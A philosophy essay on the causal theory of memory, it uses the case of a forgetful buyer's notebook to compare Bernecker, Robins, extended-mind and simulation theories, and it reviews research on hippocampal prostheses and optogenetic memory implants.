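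Schechtman doubts that anyone could move a single trace. If the brain stores many memories in the strengths of the same set of connections, no small piece of tissue will contain only the memory of the deal. Bernecker reports that she calls this the engineering version of her argument. It suggests that copying patterns of activity is more realistic than moving tissue, but it doesn't show that a trace would fail to be a memory if someone did manage to move it.

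### Manufactured traces

In the 2001 paper, Bernecker takes his example of a manufactured memory from the film *Total Recall*. The lead character, whom Bernecker calls Arnold after the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger, cannot afford a holiday on Mars, so he asks the company Rekall Incorporated to implant memories of one. It then emerges that Arnold once lived on Mars and that part of his memory has been removed. Bernecker has no doubt that the implanted traces do not make Arnold remember Mars, even if they accurately represent something he lived through. Suppose Arnold thought Mars was pretty when he lived there, and the implant now gives him the impression that he thought so. His impression would be correct, but his earlier thought would not be the reason he has it.

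Rekall's product is the brain-state version of the lucky invention. The company did not consult Arnold's past, so nothing connects his life on Mars to his present impression of it, and condition 4 fails. Arnold could not discover this by reflection. Bernecker (2025) argues that memories have no built-in mark by which we could tell them from imagination, since a fantasy can feel familiar and a real memory can feel strange. Ines could no more tell a natural trace from a manufactured one by looking inward than she can tell the six histories apart by looking at the page.

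A forger who knew the truth would be harder to exclude. Bernecker (2017) discusses a version of Kent's case in which a hypnotist gives Kent a true belief about his forgotten accident and would not have done so if it were false, so the belief is not true by chance. Bernecker says it is debatable whether Kent remembers, but he is "inclined to think" that even a deviant causal chain is compatible with remembering as long as the result tracks the past experience. Tracking, a term he borrows from Robert Nozick, means that a wide range of possible changes in the experience would have led to corresponding changes in what the person later seems to remember. He adds that his account of confabulation does not depend on this.

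This concession is hard to reconcile with the other conditions. No trace of the accident helps to produce Kent's belief, so the belief fails conditions 4 and 5. If tracking could make up for that, it could also do so for a version of Rekall that investigated each customer's past and implanted only what it found. The concession also threatens Bernecker's 2001 verdict on Oscar, his version of the original Kent, who hears his own account of an accident back from a friend. If the friend repeats the account accurately, he also tracks what Oscar experienced. To accept copied traces and reject all manufactured ones, Bernecker needs to insist on the unbroken series of traces.

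### Pete's diary

Robins argues that contiguity, the requirement of an unbroken chain, is too weak to prevent relearning. In the earlier example, Pete rode a rollercoaster with Peggy and later lost the memory in an accident. Suppose that a clinic had copied his trace of the ride to a computer before the accident and wrote it back into his brain afterwards. On Bernecker's theory, Pete remembers the ride. Now suppose that he had instead written about the ride in his diary and reads the entry after the accident. The entry's content also comes from his trace, is stored without a gap and returns to him when he reads it, and it would have been different if the ride had gone differently. If copying the trace to a computer and back preserves the memory, writing it in a diary and reading it should too. But reading about a forgotten event is a standard example of relearning.

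Peggy's testimony raises the same problem for transfers between people. On Bernecker's later view, if surgeons moved her memory trace of the ride into Pete, he could remember that the ride stopped halfway round. Peggy could also give Pete this information by telling him. Speech is slower and loses more detail than surgery might, but it leaves no gap in the causal chain.

Bernecker could reply that a diary is not a memory trace. In the 2001 paper he argues that the traces behind factual memory are dispositional beliefs, meaning beliefs that a person has without currently thinking about them, and a diary has no beliefs. But the file on the clinic's computer has no beliefs either, so if it can fill the gap between the original trace and the restored one, it is hard to see why the diary cannot.

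Bernecker's explanation of Oscar's case offers another reply, that what a memory is about depends on the direct cause of the traces that produce it. Oscar's present traces come from hearing his friend, so he remembers what the friend told him and not the accident. Pete's present traces likewise come from reading, so he will remember the diary entry. The problem with this reply is that it also applies to the clinic, where the direct cause of Pete's restored trace is the machine that wrote it. Bernecker would need to explain why the restored memory is still about the ride when the memory Pete gets from reading is only about the entry.

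Robins's remedy is to treat remembering as keeping a capacity to represent the event. The capacity must remain within one cognitive system from the experience to the recollection, and the person must be able to use it without perceiving the information again. The second requirement is her re-perception test. Pete fails it when he reads his diary, because he has to look at the diary to get the information.

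The re-perception test gives a reason to distinguish the clinic's file from the diary, because Pete never had to look at the file and can think about the ride with his eyes closed once the clinic has finished. It is less clear that he meets the one-system requirement. While the file was all that remained of the ride, Pete himself could not represent the ride, so his capacity to do so lasted only if the computer counts as part of his cognitive system. If it doesn't, Robins's conditions exclude a backup that Bernecker accepts. Philosophers have debated a similar possibility in the case of Otto, who relies on a notebook as other people rely on their memories.

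Neither of Robins's requirements would be enough by itself to rule out relearning. By noon on Tuesday, Ines can think about the 40 crates without opening her notebook, so she passes the re-perception test. But she has relearned the deal, because she gained this capacity at breakfast instead of keeping it since Monday, so the one-system requirement excludes her. If we generously count the notebook as part of her cognitive system, she meets that requirement at breakfast, and only the re-perception test excludes her.

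### When the event was the person's own act

Jane met someone who disliked her, and Kent was in a car accident. Ines made a deal, which creates a problem for condition 6 because the deal was her own act. The following argument extends Bernecker's condition and is not his own.

Suppose the witness had written about the weather. If Ines had not noticed the rain on Monday, it would still have rained and the witness would still have written "It rained". His line does not depend on her having noticed, so condition 6 excludes it. But Ines could not have agreed to take 40 crates without having 40 crates in mind. If she hadn't had that number in mind, she would probably have agreed to a different one or walked away, and the witness would have written something else. So would the accountant, because the invoice would have been different. It therefore seems that Ines would not be reading either entry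 on Tuesday if she had not represented the deal as she did. Both entries seem to meet condition 6, even though neither writer drew on her experience of the deal.

Bernecker could reply that these entries depend on what Ines did rather than on how she experienced it. The two would differ if she had misheard the seller and agreed to 40 crates while believing she was agreeing to 30.

| Entry | Number in the line if she had knowingly agreed to 30 | Number in the line if she had agreed to 40 but believed it was 30 |
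|---|---|---|
| Own entry | 30 | 30 |
| Copy | 30 | 30 |
| Returned report | 30 | 30 |
| Witness's entry | 30 | 40 |
| Inference | 30 | 40 |
| Lucky invention | 40 | 40 |

The entries that passed through Ines's mind depend on what she thought, while the witness's entry and the inference depend on what she did. Tracking must hold across a wide range of imagined changes, and a wide enough range reveals this difference. But people usually know what they are agreeing to, so cases where their thoughts and actions differ are rather remote. In the case in the table, the witness gets the number right and Ines gets it wrong, so it would be odd to disqualify his line as a source of memory because it would have been more accurate than hers.

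Condition 6 therefore easily excludes the lucky invention, but it excludes the witness and the accountant only if we give weight to cases in which Ines is confused about her own deal. Condition 4 excludes both either way, because neither took anything from a trace in Ines.

### The six entries as lines and as traces

All six entries fail Robins's test when Ines reads them on paper, because she has to perceive the information again. Judging by Bernecker's verdict on Oscar, they fail his theory too. But if Robins is right about Pete's diary, Bernecker has no good reason to reject Ines's own entry or the copy. He may also have to accept the returned report, whose content went from Ines to a colleague and back without a gap.

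The two theories differ more clearly if the information reaches Ines as a trace. Suppose a clinic can put traces into her brain overnight and has a source for each entry.

| Entry | Corresponding trace | What Ines could remember, on Bernecker's later view | What she could remember, on Robins's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own entry | Her own trace, which survived the night | That she agreed | That she agreed |
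| Copy | A replica made from a scan of her own trace | That she agreed | Nothing, unless the stored scan counts as part of her cognitive system |
| Returned report | The colleague's trace of what she told him | That Ines agreed | Nothing |
| Witness's entry | The witness's trace of the deal | That Ines agreed | Nothing |
| Inference | The trace that stores the accountant's belief | That Ines agreed | Nothing |
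| Lucky invention | A trace that the prankster designed | Nothing | Nothing |

The accountant's row is perhaps the strangest. He never saw the deal, but he worked out that Ines made it, so he can remember that she did, much as people remember that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. If surgeons move the trace of that belief into Ines, then on Bernecker's later view she can remember it too. If the accountant writes it down and she reads it, she only learns it. Anyone who finds this difference arbitrary has a reason to prefer Robins's view, which treats both as information that Ines did not keep for herself.

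An accurate forgery has to be in the first person to pass as Ines's own, and none of the traces from other people could give her a first-person memory. The copy is an exception to the general match between page and brain. The assistant's copied line is a forgery on the page because it passes for one in Ines's hand, but Bernecker would count the corresponding replica in the brain as a way of keeping a real memory.

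### Writing into brains

Neuroscientists can already influence memory by sending patterns of activity into the brain. *Memory Prosthesis* describes early work by Theodore Berger and colleagues on rats that had learned to remember a sample during a delay and then choose the option that did not match it. The researchers used a chemical to damage the connection between CA3 and CA1, two areas of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. They then bridged the damage with a chip that recorded the incoming activity, predicted the output a healthy connection would have produced, and stimulated the cells on the other side accordingly. A damaged rat succeeded less than 50 percent of the time without the chip and more than 90 percent of the time with it.

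The chip helps the rat form a new trace from its current experience, rather than copying an old trace or manufacturing one. According to *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, the method predicts output patterns from the ongoing input. A different sample should therefore lead to different stimulation, as Bernecker's counterfactual test requires. Part of the chain from experience to choice runs through electronics, so this is a real example of the kind of case he means when he says that location is inessential. Robins could accept it too if the chip counts as part of the rat's cognitive system, since the rat need not perceive anything on the chip.

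In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) identified patterns of hippocampal activity that went with successful encoding in trained rats performing a short-term memory task. They then used electrical stimulation to produce these patterns in untrained recipients. *Delaying memory decline*, a later review, describes the result as an improvement in the recipients' working memory.

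This experiment copied a pattern from one rat to another, but it does not show that a recipient remembered anything that had happened to a donor. The recipient's working memory improved, which could be because the pattern helped it encode information in its own trials. The experiment therefore supports the idea that useful patterns can move between brains, which Schechtman's engineering objection might lead us to doubt, but it is not an example of the memory transfer that Bernecker discusses.

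Researchers have done similar work in people. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* says that the laboratories involved have restored and even enhanced hippocampal memory processing in rodents, other primates and humans, using a model of how cells in CA3 and CA1 interact. The researchers use the model to generate stimulation, which they deliver while the subject is taking in the item to remember. When they build the model from a patient's own recordings, the case is like that of the rat's chip, and the result is a new trace of something the patient has really seen.

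*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to features and categories of what people see, which could bring it closer to manufacturing memories. If a device stimulated a general pattern for "animal", for example, the pattern would not specify which animal the patient had seen, and any further detail would have to come from the patient's own experience.

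Other researchers have trained animals to respond to things they had not experienced. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* describes an experiment on mice in which light could activate the nerve cells that respond to acetophenone, a chemical with a distinctive smell. The researchers switched these cells on with light while giving the mice a sugar-coated, high-fat pellet. When the mice later chose between a chamber that smelled of acetophenone and one with a control odour, they preferred the acetophenone, while control mice showed no preference. The stimulated mice had apparently learned to associate the smell with food without having smelled it during the training.

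The researchers manufactured the experience rather than the trace. They gave the mouse a false smell and a real meal, and its brain formed the association. The later preference therefore has an unbroken causal history that starts with an event in the mouse's own life. If we treat the preference as a memory of smelling acetophenone with a meal, it fails on Bernecker's theory because it is false. The equivalent of an accurate forgery would require a mouse that had once eaten a pellet in the presence of acetophenone, had lost every trace of that meal, and then received the artificial training. Its preference would fit its past, but the original meal would not have helped cause it.

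*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes memories that are partly real and partly artificial. The researchers labelled cells that were active while a mouse explored one box, then reactivated them with light while the mouse received electric shocks in a second box. They aimed to make the mouse afraid of the first box, where nothing bad had happened to it. Garner and colleagues had earlier tried something similar, activating labelled cells throughout the forebrain for minutes or hours. Their mice froze more than usual only when they were in the second box and the researchers were also activating the cells for the first.

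In these experiments, the trace of the first box comes from the mouse's own exploration, and the shock is real. The researchers manufacture only the connection between them. Bernecker's choice between copied and manufactured traces is too simple for this case, because a single memory can contain parts with the right causal history and a link with the wrong one.

The same work gives some support to Schechtman's point that memories are hard to separate. In CA1, exposure to a single box labelled 40 to 70 percent of the neurons. If two boxes each involve more than half of the cells, they must share some cells, so activating every cell for one would also activate part of the other's trace. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review of the field, describes current approaches to memory prostheses as "still largely exploratory" because researchers do not yet fully understand how human memory works.

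## Whether a notebook can hold memories, and whose entries count

If Bernecker is right that it doesn't matter where a memory trace is stored, paper might hold one as well as a clinic's computer. Martin and Deutscher had already considered storage outside the head in 1966. Sutton and Windhorst explain that Martin and Deutscher began with a rule that the causal chain from an experience to recalling it must stay inside the person's body. The rule would have excluded Kent, because for a while only Gray retained the details of Kent's accident. Martin and Deutscher still rejected the rule, because they thought it both let in and kept out too much.

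To show that it is too broad, they imagined a student who cannot remember what he read in a chemistry book and burns the formulae into his palm with a hot needle. In the exam he feels the marks and writes the formulae down correctly. The chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he burned into his palm, not what he read in the book.

To show that it excludes too much, Martin and Deutscher imagined creatures who carry metal boxes. A factory makes the boxes, and each creature receives one at birth and then gradually develops the ability to remember. A creature separated from its box can remember nothing, however recent. While connected, it can represent the past as well as we can and in all the ways we can. Martin and Deutscher thought these creatures remember, even though part of the chain runs through the box.

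The student and the creatures use stored information differently. The student can give back only what the marks supply, and he would have written the same answers if a friend had burned them into his palm while he slept. As Sutton and Windhorst interpret the case, a creature's box holds traces of what its owner experienced, and the owner remembers *with* it, much as people remember with their brains. The creatures don't consult their boxes about the past and then report what they find. Ines's notebook is outside her body, like the box, but she uses it as the student uses his palm.

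### Otto and the endorsement condition

*The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by Clark and Chalmers, gives the best-known argument that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be parts of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's stored belief guides hers.

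A natural objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" in *Supersizing the mind*. He replies that nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she first believed her memory held the address and then consulted it. If Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, the extra step is unnecessary for him too. Clark and Chalmers would presumably give a similar answer to Robins's re-perception test. They argue that if Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing from the page to his brain moves within that system, so calling it perception assumes what is in dispute.

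Clark and Chalmers do not think that every written sentence within reach is a belief. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. The information in it is directly available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook as a consequence.

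They say that the first three "certainly play a crucial role" but call the status of the fourth "arguable", since people may be able to acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had inserted by tampering with his notebook. They leave this and several other puzzle cases open, saying that they do not think all of them have categorical answers. In a footnote they allow that a state's history could affect whether it is a belief, provided that its present features matter most.

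They also remark that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, but only to show that a store of information need not be perfectly secure to hold beliefs. They do not say what Inga would believe after the operation, so the remark is of limited help with forged entries.

Ten years later, Clark was still undecided. He writes that the fourth condition looks too strong if tampering can produce beliefs, but that dropping it "opens the floodgates" to a huge number of beliefs that many people would find unwelcome. He nevertheless uses the condition to sort cases, saying, for example, that mobile access to Google would not count as part of a person's mind, partly because the user has not previously endorsed what is there.

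### A true line that someone else added

Suppose Ines meets the first three conditions. She always has the notebook with her, finds what she needs in it easily and trusts it without checking. The fourth condition then determines whether a line that someone else added is already her belief when she wakes on Tuesday.

That condition has two parts, and an accurate forgery easily meets the first. Ines knew on Monday that she had agreed to take 40 crates, so she had consciously endorsed the information, no matter who later wrote it down. The second part requires the line to be there *because* she endorsed it. Her own entry, the copy and the returned report all meet this requirement, since the assistant copied what she had written and the colleague recorded what she had told him. The other three entries don't meet it. The witness wrote his because he saw the deal, the accountant because he found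 an invoice, and the prankster because he felt like it. If the fourth condition holds, none of their lines is yet Ines's belief.

Without the fourth condition, all six are. Suppose the prankster writes his line at midnight, while the notebook is by Ines's bed. When he finishes, she has a new belief about Monday, though she is asleep and has never seen the sentence. This sounds absurd, but suppose a surgeon changes Inga's brain overnight so that she wakes up ready to say that the museum has moved to 51st Street. It would be natural to say that she now believes this, and that she believed it before anybody asked her. Anyone who says so about Inga needs a reason to treat Ines differently beyond the fact that the notebook is outside her head.

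Whether the prankster's line is true does not affect whether it counts as Ines's belief. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who once wrote 51st Street by mistake, and they say he believes the museum is there. If there had been no deal on Monday, the prankster's line would be false, but it would be just as much Ines's belief.

The case for keeping the fourth condition is stronger when many entries are added at once. Suppose a wholesaler binds a catalogue of 3,000 prices into the back of Ines's notebook. She could easily find any price and would trust it. Without the fourth condition, she would immediately acquire 3,000 beliefs about prices. The condition limits her beliefs to the prices she has accepted and that stay in the notebook because she accepted them.

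However, the condition protects against forgery only briefly. Suppose that on Tuesday Ines reads the prankster's line, accepts it and copies it onto a page of orders to expect. On Wednesday the copied line is there because she endorsed it, so it meets all four conditions even though the prankster made it up. Otto presumably also got the address in his notebook from another person or a guidebook, and it counts as his belief because he accepted it and wrote it down. The fourth condition requires that the information be in the notebook because the person endorsed it, whereas the causal theory of memory requires that it come from the person's experience of the event.

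The third condition may be the more serious problem for a forger. Ines accepts what she reads automatically because she thinks she wrote it. If she learned that someone else had written even one line, she might begin to check them all. Clark says that information in such a store should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny, so one exposed forgery could stop many of her own entries from being her beliefs until she had read and accepted them.

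### Believing it and remembering it

Even if the line is Ines's belief about Monday, it isn't necessarily her memory of Monday. She would have at most a factual memory, like the person who knows only from their parents that they visited the CN Tower.

A memory need not be a belief, either. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, imagines Dotto, who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to him. If memory required automatic endorsement, he would not remember any names. It seems more plausible that he remembers them all without believing them. Clark and Chalmers can accept this, because they offer their conditions as features of belief. But then meeting those conditions does not show that Otto's notebook contains memories.

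Someone who accepts the extended mind might still say that Gray was acting as Kent's notebook. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can store another's beliefs, as a secretary or an accountant might. Sutton and Windhorst think this misapplies the idea. Gray's information is suitably connected to the accident, but it doesn't play the right role in what Kent is doing now, because Kent can report only what Gray is currently supplying. In their view, outside resources don't do the remembering by themselves, any more than a black tie at a funeral does its wearer's grieving. Remembering can extend beyond the body when inner and outer traces work together, as they did for the couple who recovered the title *Desert Song* between them.

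This reasoning also excludes Ines when she reads her own entry, since she can report only what it supplies. It seems to exclude Otto as well. Sutton and Windhorst are sympathetic to Clark's suggestion that someone like Otto could remember with a notebook, provided that using it had become fully automatic. But however fluently Otto uses it, he gets only "53rd Street" from the page. Perhaps this matters less for an address, which is little more than the words. Monday's deal involved much more than the line records, and we would expect someone who remembered it to have kept some of the rest.

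### Whether a notebook does what memory does

In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) argues that Clark and Chalmers began with the wrong picture of ordinary memory. Their four conditions suggest a container that stores a person's beliefs and later returns them unchanged. Michaelian finds that biological memory fails three of these conditions. People store information because it is relevant in some way, whether or not they endorse it. Much of what they have stored is inaccessible at any given moment. They may also reject what they retrieve, for instance because it seems more like something they imagined.

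Michaelian then revises the conditions to fit the psychology. The person must have constant access to the store, at least some of the information must be available, the person must decide whether to accept it, and it must be there because it is relevant to them. Otto's notebook still meets these conditions. Michaelian does not discuss forgeries, but they can meet his revised fourth condition more easily than the original, since it doesn't specify who must store the information. If the witness wrote down the deal because Ines would need to know about it, his entry seems to qualify. The prankster's entry does not, unless he also meant it to be useful to her.

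Michaelian thinks even the revised conditions are inadequate, because they ignore the fact that memory is constructive. Psychologists have found, for example, that people who study a list of words such as "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas" often falsely remember that "sleep" was on it, whereas a written list would stay the same. Michaelian argues that human memory builds representations that are useful now, including representations of possible futures, and preserves information only for that purpose. People design notebooks to keep information exactly as it was. He concludes that the two have different functions, and that external memory is not a kind of memory, just as fool's gold is not a kind of gold.

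The argument relies on contested psychology. It assumes that episodic memory belongs to a wider capacity for imagining, and that factual memory is constructive too, which is less obvious. In *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, Loader (2013) makes a related objection that depends less on experiments. He thinks Clark and Chalmers make Otto's notebook resemble Inga's memory by first treating her memory like a notebook, when remembering might be better understood as something a person does.

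Michaelian says that his conclusion does not refute the extended mind thesis. A notebook could be part of Otto's mind without being memory, if it does something we would count as cognitive if a brain did it. So Ines's own entry and the prankster's could both be parts of her mind, though neither would be a memory. He also limits his conclusion to the external memories people actually have, and grants that someone could build one that worked more like a brain. Martin and Deutscher's metal box might be an example.

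### Memories spread over people and objects

Heersmink and Carter (2020), in *The philosophy of memory technologies*, describe another defense of the extended mind, due to Sutton, which accepts that notebooks and brains work differently. On this approach, an object can belong to a person's memory system because it does something the brain does badly, such as keeping a date unchanged.

Heersmink, in *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory*, applies the approach to people's memories of their own lives. His main example is a PhD graduation, which the graduate can recall without help the day after. Some years later they may still remember their pride and who was there, but need photographs to recall the dean's speech or the dinner. Decades later they may remember nothing of the day until they look at the pictures. Heersmink thinks that in this last case the person puts a memory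 together from what is left in the brain and what is in the pictures, rather than the pictures just triggering a complete memory in the brain. The memory is therefore distributed over the brain and the pictures.

Ines cannot remember Monday in this way, because nothing of it is left in her brain to combine with the page. She is more like another of Heersmink's examples, Patrick Jones, a real person who cannot form lasting new memories after a brain injury. Jones uses note-taking and mind-mapping software to keep a log of what he has done, whom he talked to and why. Heersmink accepts that Jones recovers knowledge of facts and does not re-experience the events, but holds that the information in the log "literally is Jones' memory", because it isn't stored anywhere else.

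To support this, Heersmink proposes a liberal version of the causal theory, in which a trace can be located anywhere as long as the person caused it in the right way. Jones has an experience, holds it briefly in short-term memory and then transfers it to the log. On this view, Ines's own entry could be a factual memory of the deal, and so presumably could the copy. The returned report is less certain, because the information also passed through a colleague's memory. The other three entries fail because they never passed through her short-term memory. This is the only theory considered so far that makes Ines's own entry a memory of some kind, even though nothing of Monday survives in her brain, and it does so because of where the entry came from.

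Cameras make this distinction harder to draw. Heersmink also discusses the SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures when its sensors detect a change, such as in the light. If Ines had worn one on Monday, it might have photographed the seller writing "40" on the order while she was looking out of the window. Her own camera would have added the picture to her own log, but it would not have come from her experience, so its history would be closer to that of the witness's entry. Heersmink could say that such pictures usually work together with what the person remembers. That reply doesn't cover somebody who remembers nothing, whose log could contain many entries that count as third-party even though no other person wrote them.

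Heersmink also explains why people trust their logs. The user put the information there, so anything in the log must be about an event the user experienced, and there is usually no need to check. An accurate forgery relies on this reasoning. Ines correctly concludes that the line is about something she did, but she bases that conclusion on the false belief that she wrote it.

Heersmink and Carter report an argument by Carter that information can be more secure in an external store than in the brain. People often have to rehearse a date to remember it for long, and drinking may prevent them from retaining it, whereas a date typed into a phone stays there. This advantage is only in protection against loss. The brain is much better protected against additions, since nobody can write a deal directly into Ines's brain.

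### From an extended mind to an extended self

Clark and Chalmers also suggest that Otto himself extends into his notebook. They argue that his stored beliefs are part of who he is and that some of them are in the notebook, so he is best seen as a combination of a biological organism and outside resources. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with their person. If they are right, whoever wrote in Ines's notebook overnight changed part of Ines.

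Olson, in *The Extended Self*, denies that an extended self follows from an extended mind, unless thinking beings are literally bundles of mental states. If Otto were such a bundle, a belief stored in the notebook would be part of him. But if Otto is something that *has* beliefs, a belief of his could depend on the notebook without the notebook being part of him, just as a person can have a debt that is recorded in a bank. Heersmink, in *Varieties of the extended self*, reports that Robert Wilson, who defends a form of the extended mind, similarly holds that a belief can depend on things far outside the body, but that the individual who has it is still an organism. Harris (2020), in *Why The Self Does Not Extend*, points out that if human persons are organisms or brains, no human self extends, because neither ever includes a notebook.

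Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts that Otto's notebook plays much the same role as information stored in a brain, but concludes that neither is part of the mind. She thinks the mind consists only of the experiences and attitudes that a person is having at the moment. On this view, Ines's stored beliefs about Monday would have been outside her mind even if her memory had been perfect.

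Heersmink argues that the narrative self, the life story that makes someone the particular person they are, consists of autobiographical memories. Because some of these memories are distributed over objects, he concludes that the self is too. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker objects that an extended self would keep changing its parts as people picked things up and put them down. Heersmink replies that photographs and journals often stay with a person for decades and may be more stable than the brain's records.

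That reply may answer Baker, but the argument does not show that Ines on Tuesday is numerically the same person as Monday's buyer. Heersmink himself distinguishes who someone is from whether they are the same individual over time. The argument also assumes that the objects' contents are memories. If we accept his liberal causal theory, Ines's own entry could count as a memory, but the witness's line could not, so it would have to become part of her story in some other way.

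### Making the notebook work like the box

For Ines's notebook to work like the metal box, she would have to be able to think back to Monday without reading it and have the deal come to mind, as it does for people with ordinary memories. The notebook would also have to give her more than one sentence. Martin and Deutscher's creatures can represent the past in all the ways we can, so Ines should be able to picture the seller's green coat or imitate him asking for 60 crates. Her experience of the deal would also have to have produced whatever in the notebook makes this possible, which probably means that she was connected to it on Monday. Using a paper notebook more fluently would not meet any of these conditions, and a device that met them all would hardly be a notebook.

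A stranger could write in such a device only if he knew how it stored experiences. Suppose the witness learned how and added the deal during the night, from Ines's point of view and correct in every detail. On Tuesday she would seem to remember agreeing to 40 crates, and she would be right about what happened. But her own experience would not have produced the entry she was drawing on, so on Martin and Deutscher's account she would not be remembering. The witness would have done by hand what Rekall did for Arnold. By contrast, if part of the box were failing and the assistant who made the copy transferred its contents exactly to a new part, Bernecker would say that Ines still remembered the deal.

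Anyone can write in an ordinary notebook, and what they write may soon become Ines's belief. If the notebook were good enough to hold her memories of events, a stranger could still repair or copy it, but he could not give her a memory of Monday by adding a fact that he knew but that did not come from her own experience.

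## Theories that let another person's account become a memory

By Tuesday afternoon, Ines has forgotten that she read about the crates at breakfast. When the supplier rings, she pictures herself at the counter shaking hands on 40 crates, and it seems to her that she is remembering. According to Martin and Deutscher she isn't, because nothing she retained from Monday helped to produce the picture. Some newer theories of memory make it much harder to deny that she is remembering.

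Álvarez uses the name "exclusionism" for the view that no case of relearning is a case of remembering. He attributes it to most leading writers on the subject, including Martin and Deutscher, Bernecker and Robins. His three arguments against it all have the form "if this theory of memory is right, exclusionism is wrong", so they should not persuade anyone who rejects all three theories. They also differ in strength, because in places Álvarez shows only that a theory does not imply exclusionism, not that the theory contradicts it.

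### Remembering as reliable imagining

According to Michaelian's simulation theory, remembering an event means reliably imagining it as part of one's own past. He starts from two findings in psychology. People seem to use the same brain system to picture past events and possible future ones, and picturing a future event doesn't require a memory trace of it. They also put recollections together from several sources, including what others have told them since the event.

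On this theory, Ines remembers the deal if her system for constructing events is working properly, aims to represent something from her own past, and produces an accurate representation of the deal. The system works properly, roughly, if it tends to get things right. Andonovski counts a memory process as reliable if it is accurate in significantly more than half of cases. These conditions don't require the deal to have left a trace.

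Simulation theorists argue that if some of a recollection may come from testimony, it would be arbitrary to deny that all of it may, so a true account from somebody else can be enough for a memory. This step seems too quick, because the difference between some and none often matters. A soup that is mostly vegetables is still a meat soup if it has some meat in it, but not if it has none.

In 2016 Michaelian added a condition to exclude relearning: the person must contribute at least some content to the representation. Kent seemed to fail this condition because everything he could say about his accident came from Gray. Christopher McCarroll objected that a person can store relearned information and use it later. When Ines pictures the deal in the afternoon, she is no longer looking at the notebook, so the content now comes from her. She also adds the counter and the handshake, which are not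 in the line she read.

Michaelian could have answered that the content must come from her experience of the deal, but that would have brought back the causal link his theory was meant to do without. Instead, he gave up the condition because he now thinks that a theory based on the science of memory should not add conditions merely to match people's intuitions about particular cases. He accepts that some apparent memories built from testimony are genuine.

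Simulation theory easily accounts for Sutton and Windhorst's witness to a car crash, who remembers the green car correctly only after someone else supplies its colour. Everyone accepts that later information can make a memory worse. *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a killing and then read that a blue vehicle in it was white. Many later said they had seen a white one. Sutton and Windhorst see no principled reason why the same process could not also make a memory better. A simulation theorist counts the corrected memory of the green car as a success and the memory of the white vehicle as a failure. But the witness still remembers most of the crash, so the case supports letting an outside source supply a detail, not a whole event.

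Langland-Hassan thinks that simulation theory counts far too much as remembering. He imagines learning from an exercise log that he exercised 459 days ago. He has had the same running shoes for two years and can picture himself tying them that day, no doubt accurately. On simulation theory, he apparently remembers doing it. He could remember every shower and every locked door in the same way, as long as he knew that they had happened. A simulation theorist could accept this, and Langland-Hassan grants that his objection is not decisive. He also asks why what we can remember an hour after a trip to a familiar shop so often depends on having observed that particular trip. If the answer is that the trip left its own trace, simulation theorists will need traces after all, at least to explain ordinary cases.

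### The six entries on simulation theory

Under simulation theory, an accurate account counts as a memory only if a reliable system produced it. Roger, whose accident left him prone to making up stories about his past, told one that fitted the magic show perfectly. The system that produced his story mostly makes things up, so he does not remember the show.

Ines's case is less clear. Álvarez suggests that simulation theorists might suspend judgement about people with brain injuries until scientists know whether their construction systems work properly. Let us assume that Ines's condition erases what she stored during the day but leaves her ability to construct events intact, and that her picture of the deal is accurate enough, although she may have the seller's coat wrong.

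Her system constructs her memory of Monday from what she read, so its reliability depends on the notebook's. We could judge the notebook's reliability by everything she reads there, or only by lines that reached it in the same way as this one. Philosophers of knowledge call this the generality problem, because any belief or recollection results from many kinds of process at once, and some are more reliable than others.

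| Entry | Is the process reliable, if nearly everything in the notebook is true? | Is it reliable, counting only lines written in the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Own entry | Yes | Yes, if she records her deals carefully |
| Copy | Yes | Yes, if the assistant copies accurately |
| Returned report | Yes | Yes, if the colleague remembers what she says |
| Witness's entry | Yes | Yes, if he observes carefully |
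| Inference | Yes | Yes, if invoices are a good guide to her deals |
| Lucky invention | Yes | No |

The last column gives the more natural answer about the prankster, but Michaelian's condition favours the middle column. His condition is about the system that constructs the recollection, and that system processes the prankster's line like any other. On the middle column's account, Ines could come to remember the deal from a line that somebody made up. The luck in her case was in how the line came to be true, whereas Roger's was in how his own mind produced the story.

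The middle column also has the odd implication that the prankster could deprive her of a memory without changing the entry behind it. Filling the rest of the notebook with false lines would make her system unreliable, because it would build false recollections from most of what she read. She would then fail to remember the deal even when she relied on a true line that she had written herself.

### One trace from many experiences

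Distributed causalism keeps the requirement of a causal link but changes the idea of a trace. Its supporters, including Sutton, think of memory as a network whose points stand for features of events. When two features occur together, the connection between them strengthens. A trace is a pattern of such connections, and the network stores many patterns on top of one another. In Álvarez's example, the same pattern of colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner might help someone remember a conference on one occasion and a summer school on another.

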